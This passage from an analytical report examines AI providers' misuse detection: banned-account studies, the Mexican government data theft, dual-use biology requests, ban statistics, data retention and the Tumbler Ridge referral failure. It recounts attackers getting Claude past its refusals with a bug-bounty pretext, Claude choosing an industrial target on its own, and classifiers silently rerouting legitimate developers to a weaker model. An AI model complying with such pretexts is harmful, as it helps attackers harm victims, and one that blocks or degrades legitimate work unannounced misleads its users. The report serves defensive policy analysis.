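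They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. They added these parts because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and a provider wants to catch that person early.

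Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware or other offensive tools. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest. The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it stood out because the group built orchestration software that let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next and decide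 what to do there. An unskilled attacker with good orchestration software could be more dangerous than an expert who asks Claude for one program at a time.

The evidence that skill matters little is stronger than the evidence that orchestration matters a lot. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts, and their argument about orchestration depends heavily on GTG-1002. The score also includes the model's contribution, so attackers who leave more of the work to Claude tend to score higher by definition. Guru and colleagues corrected for a similar circularity when they tested skill, but report no similar test for orchestration.

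A sample of banned accounts also omits the attackers Anthropic missed. Suppose the company catches half of the users who develop malware, because the code is easy to recognise, but only one in twenty of those who use Claude for lateral movement, because their commands resemble a system administrator's. The true numbers would then be almost equal, at 1,120 and 1,080. The published counts are as consistent with this scenario as with one in which lateral movement is rare.

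The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But they also observed more activity that implied a user was already inside a network, which suggests that at least some of the increase was real.

### The theft of Mexican government data

One of the largest known intrusions was discovered because the attackers had left their conversations with Claude where outsiders could find them. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the records while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. OpenAI, whose models the attackers had also used, did the same and thanked Gambit for contacting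 it.

The attacks began in December 2025. Early press coverage said they lasted about a month, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…*, which draws on Gambit's fuller report from April, says they ended in mid-February and counts nine government agencies among the victims. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says Gambit recovered the material in late February. If these dates are right, the bans came after the thefts were over and protected none of the nine agencies. The campaign's lead time would then be negative by at least two months.

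Some details are in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that the attackers had broken into its systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit also found that the attackers had breached several of the victims by hand, so better monitoring of Claude might not have prevented those break-ins.

Even so, Anthropic's logs contained early signs of trouble. The attackers told Claude they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report security flaws. When they asked it to delete records of its activity, Claude answered, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". They gave it a detailed plan instead, and it complied. By Gambit's account, they got past Claude's safeguards in 40 minutes, but Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign.

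A refusal followed by compliance seems a good reason to review an account, although many honest testers must produce the same sequence. Volume would have helped detection much less than it did with GTG-1002. Gambit counted just over 1,000 prompts in two and a half months, or about 13 a day, which is fewer than many programmers send. Those prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, so a monitor would have had to look at Claude's actions as well as the number of prompts.

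The evidence was split between providers, as with the dating apps. Claude did most of the hands-on work, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which the attackers gave back to Claude. OpenAI said its models had refused the attempts it identified as violations. They may have refused openly criminal requests, but a request to summarise server data could easily pass for an administrator's.

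The campaign also shows how AI can change an attacker's choice of targets. In January 2026 the attackers entered the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found no sign that they had planned to attack industrial equipment. Claude identified a server connected to the utility's control systems, classified it as a valuable target and tried unsuccessfully to guess its password. A monitor that relied on users' stated intentions would have given no warning of this attempt, because Claude chose the target.

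### How one case helps to catch the next

After GTG-2002, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of attack, added a second detection method and gave technical indicators to other organisations. Indicators are traces that others can search for, such as network addresses, website names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about three months later, but it does not say whether the new classifier helped.

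Guru and colleagues say the study of banned accounts led Anthropic to expand its classifiers to look for the techniques most common among high-risk accounts, and to work on ways to detect orchestration. Anthropic contributed some of the results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to ATT&CK. This would give companies shared names for what they see, making it easier to compare cases.

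Indicators can work very fast when they match. On October 22, 2024, a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of them, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The group had used network addresses and websites that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, which probably made the accounts easy to recognise. Anthropic stopped the misuse of Claude before it began, but outside researchers found that the group's wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

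Attackers can also make indicators useless. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected, which also changed its fingerprint. A fingerprint that once helped defenders for weeks might now be out of date before they finish sharing it. An attacker's working methods and choice of targets are harder to change, so they are probably better signals, but they are also harder to describe precisely enough for another company's software to use.

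Companies outside the AI industry share findings too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, investigated an attack on a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and sent its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use them to protect their own customers. The attackers' server was still active in June. It hosted a program that can send prompts to several companies' models from one screen, so if one provider had banned the attackers, they might have been able to switch quickly to another. The case resembles the one Gambit found, but nobody has shown that the same people were responsible.

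### What Google and Microsoft can see

Anthropic's reports mostly start from conversations with Claude. Microsoft and Google also protect customers' computers and investigate break-ins, so they can find AI-assisted attacks that didn't use their own models. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that GTG-20006 had used. Anthropic published its account of the group about two months later.

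Microsoft sometimes finds evidence of AI use in attackers' code. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack chain* mentions one North Korean group whose programs contained emoji as markers, a habit of some language models. The emoji can suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't identify the model or account, and attackers can easily remove them. Microsoft can also act against criminals' infrastructure. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes how the company worked with Europol and others to seize 330 websites belonging to a service that helped criminals get past login checks. Such a seizure affects all of the service's customers, whichever AI model they use, and Microsoft says each disruption also gives it new signals for detection.

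Google combines the two approaches. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Gemini activity, investigations of break-ins and the company's own research. In the Gemini activity, Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security flaws and test ways to exploit them. Google disables malicious accounts, as Anthropic does, and also uses classifiers and protections built into the model. By September, it was warning that criminals and states were using AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

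The May report also describes the intrusion case most likely to have had a positive lead time. Google found that several criminals were planning a mass attack with a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and believes it may have stopped the attack before it started. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the program, partly because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. It does not believe the model was Gemini. Unless the criminals ran a model on their own machines, another provider probably had the conversations in its logs, but Google found the program without having seen them.

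## Scientists and security developers whose legitimate work resembles misuse

Many people who send alarming requests are telling the truth about their work, unlike the attackers who told Claude they were authorised testers. In 2026 Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same results could help make a medicine or a weapon.

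Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 fell into the second group, so outsiders can't calculate the search's precision. Anthropic also picked a population it already distrusted, so the share of worrying projects among biologists in general is presumably much lower.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic described five cases in more detail, without naming the countries, institutions or exact techniques. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

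The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application proposing to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange. The company found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude.

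In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so all the work took place on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave mostly clerical help.

In the third case, one customer of a relay that served more than a dozen people had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for a study of how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken the viruses.

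The last two researchers worked on toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One built an atlas of animal venoms, along with software to optimise molecules based on them. The main aim was to find painkillers, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

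### Why the classifier let some of it through

Anthropic's biology classifier largely allowed the toxin work, which the company says was by design. The classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds, most of which might become drugs. Blocking all such work would also block a good deal of pharmacology. The orthopoxvirus application passed for a similar reason, since its author wanted to weaken a virus.

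A stricter classifier could have stopped all five, but it would not have shown which of the scientists to worry about. Someone who wants to disable the genes that let a virus evade the immune system might send the same prompts as someone who wants to strengthen them. A skilled wrongdoer can also describe the work in harmless terms. After Anthropic's first round of bans, papers from the chikungunya project described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

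A model that asks users about their intent may get honest answers that are wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the real purpose.

Anthropic therefore concludes that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical fields, and that evidence about the account and the institution is also needed. That seems right, but the evidence about these accounts was ambiguous too. Several of the researchers used disguised connections or randomly generated email addresses, but anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, even for wheat research. The vague progress reports look more suspicious, though scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished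 results.

Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide what they intended. It could not have relied on that rule for a scientist doing the same work in a country where it sells Claude.

### What the ban figures reveal

A provider's record of bans and appeals is the closest outsiders can get to a count of its mistakes. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. A year later it reported 1.45 million, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

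| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. Its detectors may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans.

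The estimated precision of the 2026 bans depends on assumptions about the 96.5% of banned users who did not appeal. If all of them and everyone whose appeal failed deserved their bans, precision was 99.6%. If the users who did not appeal were innocent as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, and precision was about 89%.

The true figure could easily lie outside that range. Innocent people are probably more likely than spammers to appeal, which would make the second estimate too pessimistic. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers sometimes reject appeals they should accept.

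The totals also combine bans made for very different reasons. According to Anthropic, these include repeated violations of its usage rules, breaches of its terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. Suppose that 11 million of the 11.4 million accounts were fakes that relays had created in bulk, and only 400,000 belonged to individual people. The 42,000 reversals would then be more than 10% of the bans that affected real individuals. Unless Anthropic publishes the figures by type of violation, readers can't tell how often it mistakes a virologist for someone making a weapon. The totals also exclude accounts that Anthropic should have banned but missed.

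OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for data and reports about child safety, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It files separate figures in the European Union, which count warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff typically review violations that can lead to termination and that a person reviews each appeal. Under the heading of accuracy, it described a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test but gave no error rate for bans.

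Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) records a June 5, 2026 notice on OpenAI's status page saying that a fault had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". OpenAI restored them within three hours. Later that month, in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a paying customer described losing an account and then getting it back with an apology. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the bug. If the complaint is accurate, a failed appeal is poor evidence of guilt. Counts of suspensions reversed on appeal can also miss mistakes that a company corrects before anyone appeals.

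### Developers moved to a weaker model

Security work has the same dual-use problem as biology, and far more people do it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. OpenAI added automated monitoring and reserved some abilities for vetted users. When it announced the vetting programme, it warned that the monitoring might affect legitimate developers.

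On February 12 a developer with a paid plan noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer published a log that showed the older GPT-5.2 answering instead. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's explanation that its cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users. Those affected could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to start notifying users when it rerouted them.

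The missing notices probably did as much harm as the rerouting. A developer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote some code may wrongly trust it instead of checking it more carefully or waiting.

Complaints continued after February. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counted at least ten substantial reports on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July, from people who maintained their own code, administered servers or defended networks. Vaughan blames ordinary technical words such as "token" and "payload", which appear in both attacks and routine programming. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published how the classifier works. Ten reports also can't show how common the errors were, since most people who hit a false alarm presumably rephrase the request and carry on.

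OpenAI made the process more transparent with GPT-5.6. A suspicious request now triggers a second automated check, and the user sees a message that the response may take longer. According to OpenAI, the user can retry with a weaker model, and the notice does not in itself mean that the company has found a violation. But a user with many flagged requests may face the check on every request for a while, even on unrelated subjects. New flags extend that period, and someone who defends networks for a living is likely to produce them every working day.

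Companies that build products on OpenAI's models face a larger risk. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer can temporarily lose access to the models with the strongest hacking skills after suspicious activity. If the customer labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation. If a software firm with 500 clients has not added identifiers and one client's employee tests stolen passwords, the other 499 clients could also lose the service for up to seven days, unless OpenAI's support staff restore it sooner.

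### Choosing a response to a doubtful flag

A provider that is unsure about an account has several options short of a ban.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What a guilty user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Staff or software read more of their conversations, usually without their knowledge | Everything, until somebody acts |
| Check each request again | Delays and some refused answers, perhaps on unrelated subjects | Anything that passes the check |
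| Offer only a weaker model | Worse results | The easier parts of the task, as in the bird flu case |
| Ask for identity | Handing over a document and perhaps a photograph, or losing access | Continue under a real or borrowed name |
| Suspend for a few days | Work stops, possibly for a whole company | Wait, or switch accounts |
| Ban | Loss of the service | Return through a new account or another provider |

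Two quantities determine whether a response is worth its cost. Let p be the precision of the flag, H the harm that the response would prevent if the user is guilty, and C its cost to an innocent user. The response does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

The detector in the first worked example had a precision of about 0.9%, meaning it flagged 111 innocent accounts for every malicious one. Acting on its flags is therefore worthwhile only if stopping one malicious user prevents more than 111 times the harm done to each innocent person. An extra check that delays each person by 30 seconds is worthwhile if stopping a malicious user is worth an hour of people's time. A ban that makes each person lose a week of work has to prevent harm equal to more than two years of lost work. Such a ban would easily be justified to stop a pandemic, but not to stop some spam.

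The same inequality explains why Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology questions on its strongest models. When H is enormous, even a very small p justifies a response with serious downsides. As a result, biologists get less help than other scientists do with equally innocent work.

H includes only the harm that the response prevents, and bans prevent less than they seem to. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude by other routes. An honest postdoc with one account and no contacts among resellers would have lost access for good. Bans therefore tend to be hardest on legitimate users, unless the provider can also find and close an operator's other accounts.

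A provider has time to keep watching a scientist who is still writing a grant application, because any experiment is months away. Hacking can cause damage within hours, so checking each request is probably the fairest first step there, since the checks end when the suspicious activity does.

Providers can also take small steps to reduce the harm their mistakes cause. For example, Anthropic lets banned users on its consumer plans log in to export their data, so someone banned by mistake can keep their work.

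### The dispute over zero data retention

All these responses work only if the provider has something to examine. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform, which suggests that Anthropic found the operation partly because one request took a different route.

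This is Anthropic's strongest concrete example for requiring 30 days of retention on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another reason for retention, which is that attackers steal business customers' login details, and this is hard for a provider to notice if it can't compare today's traffic with last week's.

Businesses reply that they signed the agreements to keep their data confidential. A law firm may hold privileged documents that only certain people can lawfully read. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. A provider's promise never to train on a customer's data does not remove these obligations.

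Stored data can also be stolen or demanded by a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats for the *New York Times*' copyright suit, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. According to the same analysis, many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, also declined, to avoid exposing its secret questions.

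Anthropic has since offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still listed 30 days of retention as the default for Fable and Mythos, although the trade publication CX Today reported the compromise as Anthropic dropping the requirement. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new system was ready for them.

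The design works for a bank whose employee has lost a password, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. But on the chikungunya platform, it would help the people evading the rules, because they would receive the flags. Anthropic would have to rely on its choice of customers and its real-time classifiers to prevent such misuse.

With Private Safety Processing, by contrast, OpenAI itself can act against a customer without seeing the conversations that triggered the alert. This protects confidentiality, but a wrongly accused business may have to clear its name by revealing the documents it was protecting.

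Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when DeepLearning.AI compared them. DeepLearning.AI also objected that software has to decrypt a conversation to search it, wherever the conversation is stored, so a company's systems may be able to read the data even if the company promises that its employees can't. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the software could send back, which an audit could check.

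Even under the strictest existing agreements, where Anthropic keeps no text, it keeps the results from its safety classifiers. These results help it act on known kinds of misuse but are nearly useless for new ones.

Ordinary users do not have this choice. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to its consumer plans, and the new system does not cover them either. A hospital can therefore negotiate more privacy for its patients' records than a patient can get when asking about the same illness on a consumer plan.

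### Chats that nobody else can read

A chat service can restrict message processing to the kind of sealed server hardware that Google uses for private analytics. The operator can still run a classifier there to refuse dangerous requests or count them. But its investigators can't trace suspected misuse across accounts or search last month's chats for a scam they learned about today.

Developers get no usage logs from models that run on private machines. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write dossiers on the owners of phone numbers without requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it used models on the agency's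 own machines.

Anthropic's logs still covered the weeks or months when the consultant was building the system, which was the only time a provider could have intervened. A capable model is more useful for building such a system than for running it, so developers of surveillance tools may keep using the best commercial models even when they plan to do without them later.

Stricter monitoring can also push people to other models. The chikungunya platform's developer added a feature that sent biology questions to more permissive models, with a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, and the developer told it that the feature was meant to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic would have seen only that the dangerous requests had stopped.

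### Trusted access and the people it leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI both handle dual-use work through trusted access, which opens restricted capabilities to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic now calls it the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI already runs trusted access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Security professionals can apply as individuals or through an organisation, while biologists must belong to an approved organisation. Each cybersecurity approval covers a particular person or service, project and model, and OpenAI requires a separate approval for its specialist hacking models.

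Verification helps the people who receive it much more than it helps the provider's investigators. Suppose that 4,000 of the 9,999 innocent accounts in the earlier example belong to security professionals and biologists, and the provider verifies them all. Those 4,000 people can work with far fewer interruptions, but investigators still have to sort 5,999 innocent accounts from 90 malicious ones, so precision rises only from 0.9% to about 1.5%.

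Verification also gives the provider someone to contact about suspicious activity, which it lacks with an anonymous account. If a verified tester's account suddenly starts copying a stranger's database, staff can phone the tester's employer, who may discover that someone has stolen the password.

The rules exclude many people with good reasons to ask. A retired virologist has no approved organisation, and neither does a student who wants to check a published result. A security firm can't extend its approval to its clients. People in unsupported countries can't apply at all, although most of the research Anthropic found there was ordinary science. Vaughan says some applicants for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme waited weeks, and cites one report that false flags had blocked a user from completing verification.

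Exclusion may also make reviewers more suspicious of honest people who ask a professional chemist's questions from an unverified account, once most professional chemists have verified ones. In the example above, a person asking such questions from an unverified account would still be innocent more than 98 times out of 100.

Checking credentials does not establish intent either. The scientists in Anthropic's cases seem to have been genuine, several with state funding or the backing of respectable institutions. Many could probably have passed an identity check if they had worked in a supported country. Biopreparat's scientists also had real credentials, and most would have sincerely described their work as defensive. A provider can ask a government or an independent biosafety committee to vouch for a laboratory, but if the laboratory belongs to a state weapons programme, the government's assurance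 will be false.

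## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a warning found eight months early

Bans, extra checks and identity requirements limit what a suspect can do with a model, so they help little when the suspect can cause the harm without one. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

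### The record

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the decision in a letter sent to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted a referral (a voluntary report to the police). OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

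Eight months later the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six more people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and another 27 people were wounded (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the user's ChatGPT activity only after the shooting, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The public learned of the June flag on February 21 from reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

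The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back had missed. The company found it only after the user's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary's letter does not say when the user opened the account or whether its conversations concerned violence, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI missed a second warning.

### What failed after the flag

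The detection itself worked. Software flagged one person among hundreds of millions of users, and people read the conversations in time to act. Clustering tools such as Clio would probably have missed this user.

The failures came after the warning was found, in the decision not to refer the user and in the check on returning users. A ban can disrupt a spam network that depends on a model, but this user did not need ChatGPT to carry out the attack. Only warning someone who could intervene was likely to be effective. OpenAI found the warning eight months early but did not contact the police until people had died, so the lead time was negative.

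The ban may even have reduced what OpenAI knew about the user. While the first account was open, reviewers could see whether the user's plans were becoming more specific. Once the user moved to an account that OpenAI hadn't linked to the first, the new conversations weren't connected to that history. A ban without a referral therefore depends heavily on the provider's ability to recognise the user later, though this isn't a good argument for leaving a violent user's account open.

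Recognising a returning user also helps because it changes the base rate. Many people write about violence for innocent reasons, but far fewer have lost an account over it and then opened another. A modest signal on the second account would deserve more attention than the same signal from someone without that history. The matching is still error-prone, since a shared home connection could make a sibling look like the banned user. In her letter, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, with priority for the most dangerous.

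### The old and new thresholds

In 2025, OpenAI said it might refer users who posed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria, which OpenAI had begun developing with outside experts "several months" earlier.

| | 2025 | Letter of February 2026 |
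|---|---|---|
| Standard for a referral | Credible and imminent planning, or an imminent threat of serious physical harm | An imminent and credible risk |
| Target, means and timing | No stated allowance for a user who leaves them out | The user need not discuss them |
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on OpenAI's rules | Reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
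| The account banned in June 2025 | Not referred | OpenAI would refer it |

The change in the second row seems right. Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date, so reviewers who wait for a target, a weapon and a time will mostly catch people who reveal an unusual amount about their plans.

But OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which conflicts with the aim of early detection, because the earlier a company notices a dangerous person, the less imminent the attack will look. In June 2025 the shooting was at least 225 days away, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense, yet OpenAI says it would now refer the account. The company must therefore be using the word quite loosely, and outsiders can't predict from the published standard which users it will report.

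It is also unclear from the letter whether the new criteria were in force before the shooting. If they were, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. Whenever a provider lowers its threshold, it should probably recheck the accounts it has already banned, starting with the most serious recent cases. Those users may still be dangerous, and the provider has already done much of the work of finding them.

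In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the stages in more detail. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases then get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The company has not published the criteria.

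### The apology and the lawsuits

Also in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Turki reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

By then one family had already sued in British Columbia, on behalf of a 12-year-old girl who was badly injured. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reported the suit's claim that OpenAI "had specific knowledge" of long-range planning for a mass casualty event. Most of the later cases are in a US federal court in California. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the security writer Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) counted seven family suits there in April and thirty more on September 2. British Columbia and the local school board filed the 38th on September 21. No court has tested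 the allegations in any of these cases.

The province wants to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school. It mainly alleges that OpenAI's staff identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's leadership refused. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported the same claim. O'Leary's letter mentions human review but no disagreement.

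If executives did overrule reviewers, as alleged, the 2025 threshold may not have been the main problem. In that case, reviewers recognised the danger despite the threshold, and looser criteria would not stop executives from overruling them again. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting reviewers make referrals themselves, or by requiring executives to record their reasons for blocking a referral.

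The province seems to have drafted its complaint without seeing the chats. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province plans to amend the complaint once it obtains the chats. When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any of the cases. The company has said it will do so in the appropriate forum, which it considers to be British Columbia.

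### A duty to warn

The first of the province's eight claims relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a psychotherapist at the university that he intended to kill a woman the therapist could readily have identified, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or the police.

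The argument for extending this duty to OpenAI is that the company also learned of a danger in a private conversation and had trained people assess it. But OpenAI's reviewers lack the professional relationship that a therapist has with each patient. They see a small fraction of users' conversations and have never met them. It is also unclear whether the chats identified a possible victim. Sharma points out that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026) also says that the theory is new and faces real obstacles.

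The province must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In its complaint, the province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. A call might have done so, but in *Tarasoff* the therapist did contact the campus police, who held the patient briefly and released him because he seemed rational. In Tumbler Ridge, the result would have depended on what was in the chats, what else the police knew and what the law allowed them to do eight months before the attack.

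The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, a company that describes its safeguards in public will take on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

Lawsuits like these also push companies towards reporting too much. A company may face dozens of suits from victims' families if it fails to report someone who later kills, but it will rarely be sued for reporting a harmless person, since that person may never learn who called the police and may not want to discuss the chats in court.

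### Canada's bill

In an earlier statement, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it wanted Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies. But the federal government's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced on June 10, does not require companies to report anyone to the police for planning violence.

Under section 51, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. Section 58 requires companies to give a new Digital Safety Commission the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide on police referrals. They must also report how many referrals they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, but the public version must leave out the circumstances.

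In *Everything All At Once*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) supports this choice. He argues that forcing companies to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance, and that they should disclose their policies instead. The bill provides for a review after five years, which must consider whether to impose a duty to notify the police.

Section 51 might have helped in Tumbler Ridge if the user had stated an intention to kill and then agreed to talk to a counsellor. It would not have informed anyone else. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

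The bill is not yet law. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that a Commons committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November. The minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee later that month, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### More than 200 referrals in three months

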